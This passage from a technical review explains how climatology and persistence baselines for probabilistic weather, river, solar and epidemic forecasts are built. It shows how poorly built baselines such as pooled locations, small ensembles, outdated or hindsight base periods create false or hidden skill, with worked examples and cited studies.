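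Pooling neighbouring days distorts the ensemble more where the season changes quickly. If the climatological average rises by $g$ a day, pooling $x$ days either side adds $g^2x(x+1)/3$ to the variance of the ensemble. For a rise of 1 °C a month and 15 days either side, this is 0.09 °C², which hardly matters if the anomalies have a standard deviation of 1 °C. For a rise of 5 °C a month it is 2.2 °C², which more than triples the variance. At the start of a monsoon, a wide window mixes dry-season days with wet ones. Walz and colleagues therefore chose 15 days rather than 20, although the two differed by no more than 0.03 mm a day at 98% of grid points.

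Pooling anomalies instead of values avoids most of this widening. The forecaster subtracts each date's own average, pools the resulting anomalies, and adds the average for the target date. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) uses a related method for temperature. For each place, date and time of day, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the 30 values from 1990 to 2019. It then smooths both across 31 days, with weights that decrease linearly away from the central date.

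Extra days also help less when they resemble each other. On a large, slow river, the flow might have a correlation of 0.95 from one day to the next. The 31 daily values from one year then give an estimate of the average no more precise than 1.6 independent values would, so adding years helps far more than widening the window.

Published climatologies differ even for the same variable and region. For rainfall in northern tropical Africa, *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) used the forecast date and the 2 days either side of it in each of the previous 30 years, which makes 150 members. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa* (2024) took every day of the same calendar month in earlier years, or 403 values for a forecast in January 2014. A forecast for 31 January therefore uses the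 30 days before that date and none after it. *Machine learning models for daily rainfall forecasting in Northern Tropical Africa* (2024) adopted the same calendar-month window with 12 years of data, for 372 members. For rainfall worldwide, *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) drew 50 members at random from 19 years and a 15-day window, always at the same time of day as the target. By the formula above, using 50 independent members raises the CRPS by about 2%.

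### A river climatology in 11 percentiles

In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) forecast river flow across Europe up to ten days ahead. Their climatology uses a hydrological model's reconstruction of past flows from 1992 to 2025. For each day of the year, they pooled the values in a 31-day window from all 34 years, which gives 34 × 31 = 1,054 values. They reduced these to 11 percentiles at 10% intervals and treated them as an 11-member ensemble. The record includes the test years, 2024 and 2025, so a small share of the baseline's data comes from the period being forecast.

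Percentiles take far less storage than 1,054 values for each day at each of 5.2 million grid points. They can also represent the distribution better than the same number of random past values, which would worsen the CRPS by 9%. But if eleven percentiles are spaced 10% apart, they must include the lowest and highest values. An ordinary ensemble gives every member equal weight, so the highest of the 1,054 flows gets a probability of 1 in 11. This makes climatology easier to beat than it should be on a river with rare, large floods.

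The CRPS implies that the member of rank $m$ out of $M$ represents the probability level $(m-0.5)/M$ (Ben Bouallègue, 2015, *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach*). Eleven members should therefore be at 4.5%, 13.6% and so on up to 95.5%.

### Why bare persistence is at a disadvantage

The CRPS penalises bare persistence for having no spread. If the errors of persistence are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its CRPS averages $0.80\sigma$. A normal distribution centred on the same value, with standard deviation $\sigma$, averages $0.56\sigma$, which is 29% lower. An ensemble could therefore have a skill score of 0.29 against bare persistence even if its central forecast were no more accurate than the latest observation.

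Leaving out the spread worsens climatology's score just as much. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared the climatological average with the climatological distribution as forecasts of land temperature about four weeks ahead in a simulated climate. The average had a CRPS of 1.70 °C, and the distribution had 1.16 °C.

For persistence, Shams Eddin and colleagues used the flow from the day before the forecast and kept it constant for all ten days. They scored it only alongside other single-valued forecasts, which avoids the mismatch. Climatology was therefore the only simple baseline in their CRPS results, which cannot show whether their forecast ensemble would beat a persistence ensemble with a reasonable spread. Persistence might have been hard to beat, since it used the reconstructed river flow, while the machine-learning models had to infer the state of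 the river from weather data.

Ben Bouallègue proposes keeping the single-valued forecast and comparing it with each percentile of the ensemble in turn, after discounting the systematic errors that a statistical correction could remove from either. The comparison then measures how much information each forecast contains. More often, forecasters add a spread to persistence.

### Spread from past changes

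The most direct method is to collect past changes over the same lead time and add each one to the latest value. For a forecast two weeks ahead, these changes are the differences between past values two weeks apart.

Epidemic forecasters use a closely related method. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams in the United States, created its baseline in May 2020, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The baseline's median is the latest reported value, and its spread comes from past weekly changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* used this baseline as a neutral reference point for comparing 28 models.

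*Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus, describes the calculation in more detail. It adds each past change to the latest value twice, once with its own sign and once reversed, so that the median stays at the latest value. It then replaces any negative counts with 0. For example, if there were 40 deaths last week and the past weekly changes were +10, −20 and +50, the members for next week are 0, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, where the 0 replaces −10.

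The hubs use weekly changes even for longer lead times. Their baseline is a random walk that adds a new weekly change for each week ahead, which is accurate only if successive changes are independent. In a growing epidemic, one rise tends to follow another. If weekly changes have a standard deviation of 20 deaths, a four-week random walk has a standard deviation of 40, but the true figure would be 80 if every week repeated the previous week's change.

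A random walk is instead too wide for anomalies that return to normal. In red noise with a monthly correlation of 0.8, the change over four months has a variance of $1.18s^2$, while four independent monthly changes would add up to $1.6s^2$. Changes measured over the full lead time give the right spread in both cases, but a year of data contains only 13 separate four-week changes.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* kept the spread of its baseline the same at every lead time and estimated it from the last five observations. The team specified only that baseline in advance and later added two that were "simple, but not completely naive". The first continued the growth rate between the last two observations, so with 100 cases two weeks ago and 120 last week, it would forecast 144. The second used exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations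 most heavily.

For a strongly seasonal variable, the forecaster should collect changes in the anomaly rather than in the raw value. Otherwise the spread includes the seasonal change, and reversing the signs turns every past spring warming into an equally likely cooling.

### Damped anomaly persistence as an ensemble

Martin and colleagues built a probabilistic version of damped anomaly persistence for weekly averages centred 28 days after the start of the forecast. They treated each variable and each cell of the global grid separately, in four steps:

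1. Average the seven days up to the start and subtract the climatology for those days. This gives the initial anomaly $x'$. Do the same for the target week to get the target anomaly $y'$.
2. Take all the training cases that started in the same calendar month and fit a straight line through zero, $y' = ax'$. The least-squares slope is $a = \sum x'y' / \sum x'^2$.
3. For a new forecast, multiply the initial anomaly by $a$ and add the climatology of the target week.
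4. Calculate $b$, the root-mean-square error of the fitted line in the training cases. For each member, add $b$ times a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The following invented example has only four training cases for one cell, all of which started in May.

| Case | Initial anomaly (°C) | Target anomaly (°C) | Fitted anomaly (°C) | Residual (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
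| 1 | +2 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The products of the two anomalies sum to 4 and the squared initial anomalies sum to 10, so $a$ is 0.4. The squared residuals average 0.6, so $b$ is 0.77 °C.

Suppose the past week averaged 12.5 °C, the climatology for that week is 11 °C, and the climatology for the target week is 13 °C. The initial anomaly is +1.5 °C, and damping reduces it to +0.6 °C, so the ensemble is centred on 13.6 °C. If the first three random numbers are −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the first three members are 12.7, 13.8 and 14.3 °C. If the target week averages 14 °C, the CRPS is 0.40 °C for the central value alone and 0.26 °C for a large ensemble built this way.

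The fitted slope includes the ratio of the two seasons' standard deviations, which damping by the correlation alone leaves out. Fitting each calendar month separately also lets the correlation change through the year.

This baseline's weakness is that it is fitted to few independent cases. Forecasts started in the same month of the same year share much of their weather, so a 37-year training record may contain little more than 37 independent cases for each month. Because of sampling error, a slope fitted to 37 cases beats climatology on average only if the correlation exceeds about 0.16. In many places the correlation four weeks ahead is weaker than that, and in the tests by Martin and colleagues this baseline scored worse than climatology over land.

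Martin and colleagues draw the noise independently in each grid cell, which is harmless when they score each cell separately. But in an average over 100 equal cells, independent noise shrinks to a tenth of its size, while real forecast errors in neighbouring cells tend to have the same sign and cancel much less. The members' regional averages would therefore have too little spread, making the ensemble overconfident.

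Second, the noise follows a normal distribution. For another statistical model in the same paper, they tested both normal noise and the anomalies of past years on the same calendar dates. The global scores were very similar. Normal noise scored somewhat better over the tropical oceans, where the past anomalies had too much spread, and worse at high latitudes, possibly because variability there is more seasonal or less normally distributed. In theory, the spread of past anomalies is too large by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, because it doesn't account for the information the initial anomaly provides about the outcome. Multiplying the past anomalies by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ would correct their spread and keep the shape of their distribution.

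### Clear-sky persistence and the persistence ensemble

Solar forecasters face a daily cycle so large that simple persistence is useless after a few hours. They remove it with a clear-sky model, which calculates how much sunlight would reach the ground without clouds. The measured sunlight divided by the clear-sky value is the clear-sky index. Clear-sky persistence, also called smart persistence, assumes that this index stays constant. *Deep and Probabilistic Solar Irradiance Forecast at the Arctic Circle* (2024) writes it as

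$$f(t+h) = \frac{x(t)}{cs(t)}\,cs(t+h)$$

where $x$ is the measured sunlight, $cs$ the clear-sky value and $h$ the lead time.

Suppose the clear-sky value is 300 watts per square metre at 8 a.m. and 800 at noon, and a sensor measures 180 at 8 a.m. The index is 180/300, or 0.6, so the forecast for noon is 480. Simple persistence would forecast 180. Anomaly persistence, which subtracts instead of dividing, would carry forward a deficit of 120 and forecast 680. Division works better here because a given layer of cloud blocks roughly the same share of strong and weak sunlight. In the evening, when the clear-sky value has dropped to 100, subtraction would forecast −20 and division 60.

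Dividing the reading by the clear-sky value is unreliable near sunrise, when both numbers are small. If the clear-sky model gives 20 and the sensor reads 26, the index is 1.3, which implies 1,040 at noon, well above the clear-sky value. At night the index is undefined. For forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, the Arctic Circle study therefore suggests scaling the readings from each of the last 24 hours to the matching hours ahead. The same method works for solar panel output. *SolarBench* (2026) describes two ways to get the clear-sky output: simulating it from the panels' specifications, or fitting a curve to their output on past cloudless days.

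The clear-sky value is an upper reference point, while climatology is an average, so damping has to pull the clear-sky index towards its long-term mean rather than towards 1. Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, tested such a combination of persistence and climatology on the plains of south-eastern South America. Its root-mean-square error was almost as low as that of a regression on the last five measurements. They also found that which baseline was hardest to beat could depend on the error measure.

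The persistence ensemble builds its members from several recent values of the clear-sky index. For forecasts within the hour, *Short-Term Solar Irradiance Forecasting Using Calibrated Probabilistic Models* (2020) compares its models with a version that uses the past two hours. If three of the recent values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the clear-sky value at the target time is 800, the members are 400, 480 and 720. The ensemble needs no long record, but its spread reflects only how variable the sky has just been. After two hours of unbroken sunshine, the members are almost identical even if clouds are approaching.

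The result also depends on how many past values the forecaster includes. In *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance* (2019), Dazhi Yang therefore proposed using every past index value for the same time of day. He called this the complete-history persistence ensemble, but it is a climatology of the index, because it contains no information about current conditions and its score does not depend on lead time. In *Probabilistic solar forecasting* (2023), Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz compare it to the rainfall climatology of Walz and colleagues.

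Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, grouped past measurements by clear-sky value instead, in bins 40 watts per square metre wide. At Payerne, in Switzerland, the CRPS was 143 for a climatology that pooled all times, 65 for Yang's version and 58 for the binned one. The binned version matched or beat Yang's at all 20 of their sites, but they calculated its score from the same data that filled the bins, which may explain part of its lead. Gneiting and colleagues replace the bins with a regression that assumes only that a higher clear-sky value shifts the whole distribution upwards.

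### What a study has to report

In *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts*, Doubleday and colleagues found that solar studies built their baselines in widely different ways, and compared ten variants. The terms "persistence ensemble" and "climatology" therefore don't fully specify a baseline unless the study also describes how the baseline was built.

The error that a trend causes in the baseline depends on the base period. If a place warms by 0.03 °C a year, the average of the previous 30 years is 0.47 °C too cold for the current year, and the average of the previous 20 is 0.32 °C too cold. A fixed base period of 1990–2019 would be 0.62 °C too cold by 2025. A study should therefore state whether its base period moves forward with the forecasts, whether that period includes the test years, and whether a trend was removed before pooling. It should also give the width of the window, any weights,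 and whether values or anomalies were pooled.

For persistence, the study should state how many hours or days of observations are averaged to get the initial state, and when the last of them became available. The COVID-19 hub used the latest value available when it created the forecast. The date matters because health agencies revise their counts, and a baseline that starts from a corrected count uses information that forecasters did not yet have.

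For a damped baseline, the study should also say which years were used to fit the multiplier and whether it varies by place, season and lead time. It should give the number of ensemble members, what makes them differ, and whether their spread grows with lead time. It should say whether the CRPS formula corrects for ensemble size. Without that correction, a 10-member climatology scores 10% worse than the full distribution it represents, and a 50-member forecast drawn from the same distribution would appear to have about 7% skill against it only because it has more members.

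## How a poorly built climatology produces false skill

False skill is a positive skill score for a forecast that contains no information about the particular day or season. It appears when the baseline climatology omits a pattern that past observations show, such as the difference between a wet coast and a dry plain. Conversely, a forecast with real information can score below zero because its ensemble is small or because the baseline uses data that weren't available when the forecast was made.

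### Pooling places with different climates

Suppose rain falls on 10% of days in one town and on 90% of days in another. A forecaster who knows only these two rates gives a 10% chance every day in the first town and a 90% chance every day in the second. Her Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both. The local climatology has the same score, so her skill is zero. An evaluator who pools the data from both towns finds rain on half of all days and uses a constant 50% forecast as the baseline, which scores 0.25. Against that baseline, the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

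If the local rate $p$ varies between cases and averages $\bar p$, a forecast of the local rates has a Brier skill score against the pooled rate of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

In the two towns this is 0.16/0.25. Other measures have the same problem. The ROC area is the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting half. A forecaster with no skill should get 0.5, but here gets 0.9.

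Thomas Hamill became interested in the problem after one of his evaluations made five-day wind forecasts look far more skilful than experience suggested. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Daily maximum temperatures vary at random around $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. For each of 40,000 days, they drew a 100-member ensemble from each island's own climatology and scored its forecast of whether the temperature would exceed zero. The Brier skill score, the ROC skill score and a score for yes-or-no forecasts all rose as $\alpha$ increased. The variance formula gives a false Brier skill of about 0.47 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.91 when $\alpha$ is 2. In the second case, a useless forecast scores only 0.09 below a perfect one, which also makes it hard to tell a good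 model from a mediocre one.

Their second experiment concerned weighting. Temperatures on both islands now averaged zero, and the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts for island 1 were still random, while those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. They used the equitable threat score, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, close to the average of island 1's zero and island 2's 0.42. They then tripled the standard deviation on island 2, so that the event occurred there on 26% of days, compared with 2% on island 1. Island 2's score rose only to 0.53, but the pooled score rose to 0.50, even though the forecasts for island 1 still had no skill, because island 2 supplied more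 than 98% of the hits.

The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of one-to-two-day rainfall forecasts for the contiguous United States on whether more than 5 mm would fall in 24 hours. A single table of hits and misses for the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often the event occurs, scored each group separately and averaged the results by area, they got about 0.28. The forecasts had skill, but much less over most of the country than the pooled score implied. The statistician William Cochran had warned in 1954 against adding up such tables when the underlying probabilities differ.

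An evaluator can correct for this in three ways, which give different results. Suppose a forecast has a Brier skill score of 0.5 where the event occurs half the time and zero where it occurs 2% of the time.

- Giving each place its own climatology and then pooling the errors removes the false skill, but the result is 0.46, because the first place has far larger errors to remove.
- Averaging the two local skill scores gives 0.25, though in small samples one dry place with a single rainy day can distort the average.
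- Redefining the event as, say, rain above the local 90th percentile makes it equally common everywhere, but it may no longer be the event that users care about.

Hamill and Juras also recommend running a climatological forecast through the scoring procedure first, to confirm that it gets zero.

### When a single base rate is harmless

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) calculated Brier skill scores for GenCast, a machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, against one fixed event probability for the whole globe. For an event such as "below freezing", this would be a serious flaw. If a third of cases came from places that are always frozen, a third from places that never are, and a third from places that are frozen half the time, a forecast that only gave each place its own rate would have a skill score of 0.67.

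But Price and colleagues scored events such as temperature above the 99th percentile at each grid point. Such events are about equally common everywhere, as in the third remedy, so pooling locations does little harm.

The paper calculated each percentile from all seasons and hours together, which can create false skill. Suppose that at every grid point all readings above the 99th percentile occur in one quarter of the year and at one of the four daily reading times. The event rate is then 16% in those cases and zero in the rest, and a forecaster who knows only the date and time has a skill score of 0.15. For the 99.99th percentile, the same calculation gives less than 0.002. This false skill therefore matters for moderately rare events and almost vanishes for the rarest. It also has little effect on the paper's main comparison, between GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble, because dividing two errors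 by nearly the same baseline rarely changes which is smaller.

For tropical cyclones, Price and colleagues measured economic value, which is the expense a user saves by acting on the forecast instead of the base rate, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. Their base rate was again global, although cyclones are confined to certain seas and seasons. A user for whom preparing costs 1% of the loss from an unexpected cyclone should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 1%. The analysis had an average of 1.5 cyclones at a time on a grid of about 65,000 one-degree cells, so the global rate is 0.002%, and this user would never prepare based on it. A local climatology would change that decision only in cells with a rate above 1%, and all cyclones could fall in such cells only if they were confined to about 150 of them. The global rate is therefore probably harmless for this user, but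 not for one whose preparations cost a hundredth as much.

### Small ensembles and negative scores

Pooling makes useless forecasts look good, whereas a small ensemble makes useful ones look bad. Take an ensemble of $M$ members, each of which independently predicts the event with its exact climatological probability $p$. The forecast probability is the share of members that predict the event. It averages $p$, with a variance of $p(1-p)/M$. Because the members are unrelated to the outcome, this variance simply adds to the outcome's own variance, and the expected Brier score is

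$$p(1-p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

A constant forecast of $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, so the ensemble's expected skill score is $1 - (1 + 1/M) = -1/M$. This is −0.02 for 50 members, −0.1 for ten and −1 for a single member. These values are the same as with the CRPS.

The penalty also affects ensembles with real skill. *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) includes a result for reliable forecasts, meaning those in which events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The expected score of a reliable ensemble with $M$ members is $1 + 1/M$ times that of an infinite one. A ten-member ensemble therefore shows positive skill only if the same model with unlimited members would have a skill score above 1/11, or about 9%, and many seasonal forecasts have less skill than that.

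Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues proposed a correction in *A debiased ranked probability skill score* (2005). They gave the baseline the same handicap, by replacing the exact climatological probabilities with those from random samples of past years, each as small as the forecast ensemble. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced the repeated sampling with a formula. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, showed that it simplifies to

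$$1 - \frac{\text{RPS}}{(1 + 1/M)\,\text{RPS}_{\text{clim}}}$$

With three equally likely categories, climatology's ranked probability score averages 0.444. A ten-member ensemble whose score averages 0.45 has an RPSS of −0.01 before the correction and 0.08 after it.

Tippett also proved that the corrected value is an unbiased estimate of the infinite ensemble's skill for reliable forecasts, and found by simulation that it overestimates the skill of overconfident ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an event occurs half the time, and all ten members always agree and are right 75% of the time. The Brier score is 0.25, the same as climatology's, and adding members would not change it because they would agree too. Yet the correction raises the skill score from 0 to 0.09. The more general estimate that Ferro and colleagues describe avoids this by basing the adjustment on how much the members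 disagree, so in this example the adjustment is zero. The estimate requires at least two members, and they must be interchangeable, so that relabelling them makes no difference.

Someone comparing two models with different ensemble sizes needs to correct for sampling noise, but someone deciding whether to use a ten-member forecast does not, because that noise is part of the forecast she will receive.

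Simon Mason argued more broadly in *On using "climatology" as a reference strategy* (2004) that forecasts with negative skill scores can still contain useful information, because any departure from climatology that is unrelated to the outcome lowers the expected score. Suppose an event occurs half the time, and a system alternates between forecasts of 20% and 80%. The event follows 40% of the low forecasts and 60% of the high ones. The forecasts distinguish better chances from worse, but their Brier score is 0.28 and their skill score against climatology is −0.12. In general, if the observed frequency rises by $b$ for each unit of forecast probability, an unbiased forecast beats climatology only when $b$ exceeds 0.5. Anomaly persistence has the same threshold, because in both cases a forecast below it departs too far from normal. Here $b$ is one third, and shrinking the forecasts to 40% and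 60% would give a skill score of +0.04.

Mason's alternative baseline is the score that the same probabilities would get if they had no relation to the outcomes. In the example this is 0.34, which gives a skill score of +0.18, and the skill score is positive whenever $b$ is above zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, object that this baseline changes with each set of forecasts and that a positive value need not mean skill. They also prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same expected value. Evaluators therefore have to choose between the two properties, and Jolliffe and Stephenson would keep propriety and require a forecast to beat the best unskilled competitor.

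Mason's later view is closer to theirs. In *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008), he writes that uninformative forecasts should score differently because climatology is the only reliable one. As issued, the system in the example is thus worse than climatology, but its negative score does not justify discarding it before trying to recalibrate it.

### An outdated base period

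A warming trend makes the expected temperature differ between years, just as geography makes it differ between islands. In the earlier example of a place that warms by 0.03 °C a year, the 1990–2019 average is 0.62 °C too cold by 2025. A forecast that always adds 0.62 °C to the old average contains no information about how one year will differ from the next. If the trend has added $b$ degrees and the anomalies around it have a standard deviation of $s$, this forecast's skill score against the old average is $b^2/(s^2+b^2)$. That is 0.09 where $s$ is 2 °C, 0.28 where it is 1 °C and 0.81 where it is 0.3 °C. Skill from the trend is therefore largest where temperatures vary least from year to year, as in the tropical oceans or the global average.

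An outdated climatology also produces false skill in category forecasts. If $s$ is 1 °C, 58% of years now fall in the "warmer than normal" third of the old climatology. Issuing the updated probabilities every year, with no other information, gives an RPSS of 0.20 against the old climatology.

Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, show how a trend affects other measures. They used a German climate model's hindcasts of global average temperature, with three members started every year from 1960 to 2000, and scored the second year of each hindcast.

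| Measure | 1962–1981 | 1982–2002 | 1962–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Reliability error (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.009 |

The combined period looks better than either half on both measures, although it contains only the same forecasts. The reliability error measures how far forecast probabilities are from observed frequencies, here for a temperature above the long-term average. The model gave this event too high a probability in the first half and too low in the second, so the errors largely cancelled when the halves were combined.

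Fricker and colleagues distinguish two ways the trend contributes to the correlation. First, a model may correctly predict the warming between the start of the forecast and its target, which is genuine skill. The second contribution, which they call spurious, arises because even a useless hindcast tends to resemble the observations it started from, and over several decades those observations rise along with the outcomes.

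When two periods are combined, an average score such as the mean squared error always lies between the scores for the separate periods. A skill score can fall outside that range if the evaluator recalculates the climatology for the combined period. For example, a forecast of each period's own average has no skill within either period, but it has skill against the combined average if the two averages differ.

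The baseline should be adjusted for the warming trend, because anyone with the temperature record can see the warming and a model should get credit only for what it adds. Sea-ice studies often remove the trend before scoring for this reason. An unadjusted baseline also lets developers raise their skill scores by choosing an older base period. In a satirical conference talk, *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?* (Mason, 2007), the first trick for overselling a forecast is to pick the score or reference that makes it look best.

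Skill measured against an old 30-year average is a fair measure of a forecast's benefit to someone who still plans with that average. As the climate warms, a power company that plans for winter this way will buy too much fuel, and a forecast that corrects this saves money whether the information comes from today's ocean temperatures or from rising greenhouse gases. But the company could get much of the same benefit from a newer average, at no cost, so skill against the old average cannot show that the ensemble was worth running. A study can measure both the benefit to the company and the value added by the ensemble by reporting skill against both averages.

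Adjusting for the trend also adds error, because the forecaster must estimate the trend from earlier years. With 30 independent years, extending a fitted straight line to the next year adds $0.14s^2$ to the squared error. Using the plain 30-year average adds $0.03s^2$ for sampling error, plus 0.22 °C² because the average lags behind a warming of 0.03 °C a year. Where $s$ is 1 °C, the line is the better baseline, with a squared error of 1.14 °C² against 1.25 °C² for the average. Where $s$ is 2 °C, the average is better, with 4.35 °C² against 4.56 °C². A trend line fitted to the test years as well would have a smaller error in both places, but it would use data that no forecaster had at the time.

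### Climatology computed from the test period

A baseline built with hindsight is too accurate. If an evaluator uses the event's frequency in the $n$ independent test cases as the climatological probability, the baseline's expected Brier score falls from $p(1-p)$ to $(1-1/n)\,p(1-p)$. With 20 seasonal forecasts, a forecaster who always gave the exact long-run probability would have a skill score of about −0.05. If the frequency came from 20 earlier years instead, the same forecaster would score about +0.05, because the baseline would contain sampling error. For a seasonal system with little skill, a difference of 0.1 can determine whether the published result is positive.

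Jolliffe and Stephenson also point out that the Brier skill score is no longer proper when the baseline depends on the test outcomes, except in the limit of very large samples. This means forecasters may improve their scores by stating probabilities they do not believe.

Calculating separate local rates, the remedy for pooling, makes this leakage worse. A single rate calculated from a full year of global data, as in the GenCast paper, has almost no leakage. But if an evaluator divides 1,000 independent forecasts into 100 local groups of ten and calculates a rate for each, the baseline's error is 10% too low. Hamill and Juras therefore prefer a climatology from a long independent record or, failing that, cross-validation.

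A leave-one-out climatology, which averages every year except the one being tested, is a sound baseline for squared error, but its correlation with the outcomes is meaningless. The average is lowest when the omitted year was warmest, so the correlation is exactly −1.

Leakage into the forecasts, by contrast, inflates their skill. Mason warns that cross-validation may not prevent this when developers choose from many candidate predictors. If they withhold only one or a few years at a time, they can substantially overestimate skill even when they repeat the predictor selection at every step, and they may have to withhold up to 60% of the cases. Developers can instead train on the first years only, forecast the next year, add it to the training data and repeat. This imitates real forecasting, though it may understate future skill because the early forecasts are based on little data.

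Hindsight can also enter through the model's own climatology. Forecasters usually correct a climate model by subtracting its average over past hindcasts, which removes any constant bias. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, studied this correction in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They conclude that many hindcast studies probably overestimate the skill achievable in real forecasts, because the correction uses observations from the period being assessed. Suppose a model was 0.5 °C too cold in the past but is only 0.2 °C too cold now. A real forecast corrected with past data is 0.3 °C too warm, which adds 0.09 °C² to its squared error. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, this lowers the skill score by 0.14. A hindcast corrected with data from the recent years would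 not show this loss. Since bias changes by different amounts in different models, the best model in hindcasts may not be the best in real time.

Fricker and colleagues regard a reference period that ends before the first hindcast as ideal, although they did not have the data to use one. Such a period avoids hindsight, but in a warming climate it becomes outdated as the hindcasts proceed. A base period that moves forward and always stops before the forecast date limits both problems, but "normal" then changes every year, so a seasonal temperature that counted as warm in 1995 might count as average in 2020.

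## Scoring the same forecasts against different baselines

If the forecasts stay the same and only the baseline changes, the skill score changes only because the baselines have different errors. Suppose two baselines have average errors $A_1$ and $A_2$ over the same cases, and a forecast has skill scores $SS_1$ and $SS_2$ against them. Then

$$1 - SS_2 = (1 - SS_1)\,\frac{A_1}{A_2}$$

A skill score of 0.8 against climatology means the forecast has a fifth of climatology's error. If persistence has half of climatology's error, the same forecast scores 0.6 against persistence. A researcher can therefore find out how much an easy baseline inflates skill by scoring the baselines, without running the forecasting system.

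### Twenty-three baselines for European rivers

Pappenberger and colleagues scored forecasts from the European Flood Awareness System against 23 baselines at lead times of 1 to 10 days, with daily start dates from 2009 to 2012. The system feeds weather forecasts into a hydrological model, which simulates how rain and snowmelt reach rivers. The main results are CRPS values averaged over every cell of a 5 km grid of Europe. To keep large rivers from dominating the average, the researchers first rescaled the flows by each cell's mean and standard deviation.

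Nine of the baselines used only past river flows. They included the latest flow repeated, averages over the last week to two months, the ten latest flows treated as an ensemble, and long-term averages. The other 14 came from running the hydrological model with something simpler than a weather forecast. One repeated the latest day's temperature and rainfall throughout the ten days. Another formed an ensemble from the weather that followed the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years. Seven of the 14 assumed no rain.

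The table shows which baseline was hardest to beat and what skill score it would get against the two baselines the flood system was using at the time.

| Flows scored | Lead time | Hardest baseline | Its skill against the latest flow | Its skill against the long-term average flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | up to 2 days | latest weather repeated | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| All | 3–10 days | weather of 20 past years | 0.45 | 0.68 |
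| Rising rivers | up to 2 days | latest flow repeated | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rising rivers | 3–10 days | weather of 20 past years | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Lowest fifth | 3–10 days | 20 past years, without rain | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Highest fifth | 3–10 days | latest weather repeated | 0.63 | 0.78 |

At 3 to 10 days, a flood system could have had a skill score of 0.68 against the average flow even if its weather forecasts were no better than old weather records. A published skill score of 0.80 against the average flow would be 0.38 against the hardest baseline, by the conversion formula.

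The baseline that repeats the latest weather works for a day or two, but repeating a summer cloudburst for ten days produces an unrealistically large flood. This baseline did well on the highest flows, probably because most days with very high flow come after the peak. Among the baselines that used only flows, the latest flow was best up to day 3, and the ensemble of the ten latest flows was best after that. Long-term averages were worst, with almost the same error at every lead time.

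Some of the inflated skill comes from how the baselines express uncertainty. The long-term average was a single value for the whole year, with no seasonal cycle or spread, whereas the 20-year weather baseline was an ensemble. If persistence's errors are normally distributed, giving it a correct spread would lower its CRPS by 29% and cut the 0.45 in the table to about 0.22. The 0.34 at short lead times doesn't have this problem, because both baselines there are single values.

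Spread matters just as much when a study compares persistence with climatology. For normally distributed anomalies with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, undamped anomaly persistence without a spread has an average CRPS of $0.80s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and the full climatological distribution has $0.56s$. Persistence therefore scores better than climatology only if $r$ exceeds 0.75, instead of the usual 0.5.

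None of the 23 baselines was anomaly persistence, damped or undamped. On most rivers the average flow changes little in ten days, so undamped anomaly persistence would have scored about the same as repeating the latest flow. Damped anomaly persistence could have done better, because a river in flood usually returns towards its normal level within days. The comparison shows that plain persistence and plain averages are easy to beat, but it doesn't show how well a forecaster could do with flow records alone.

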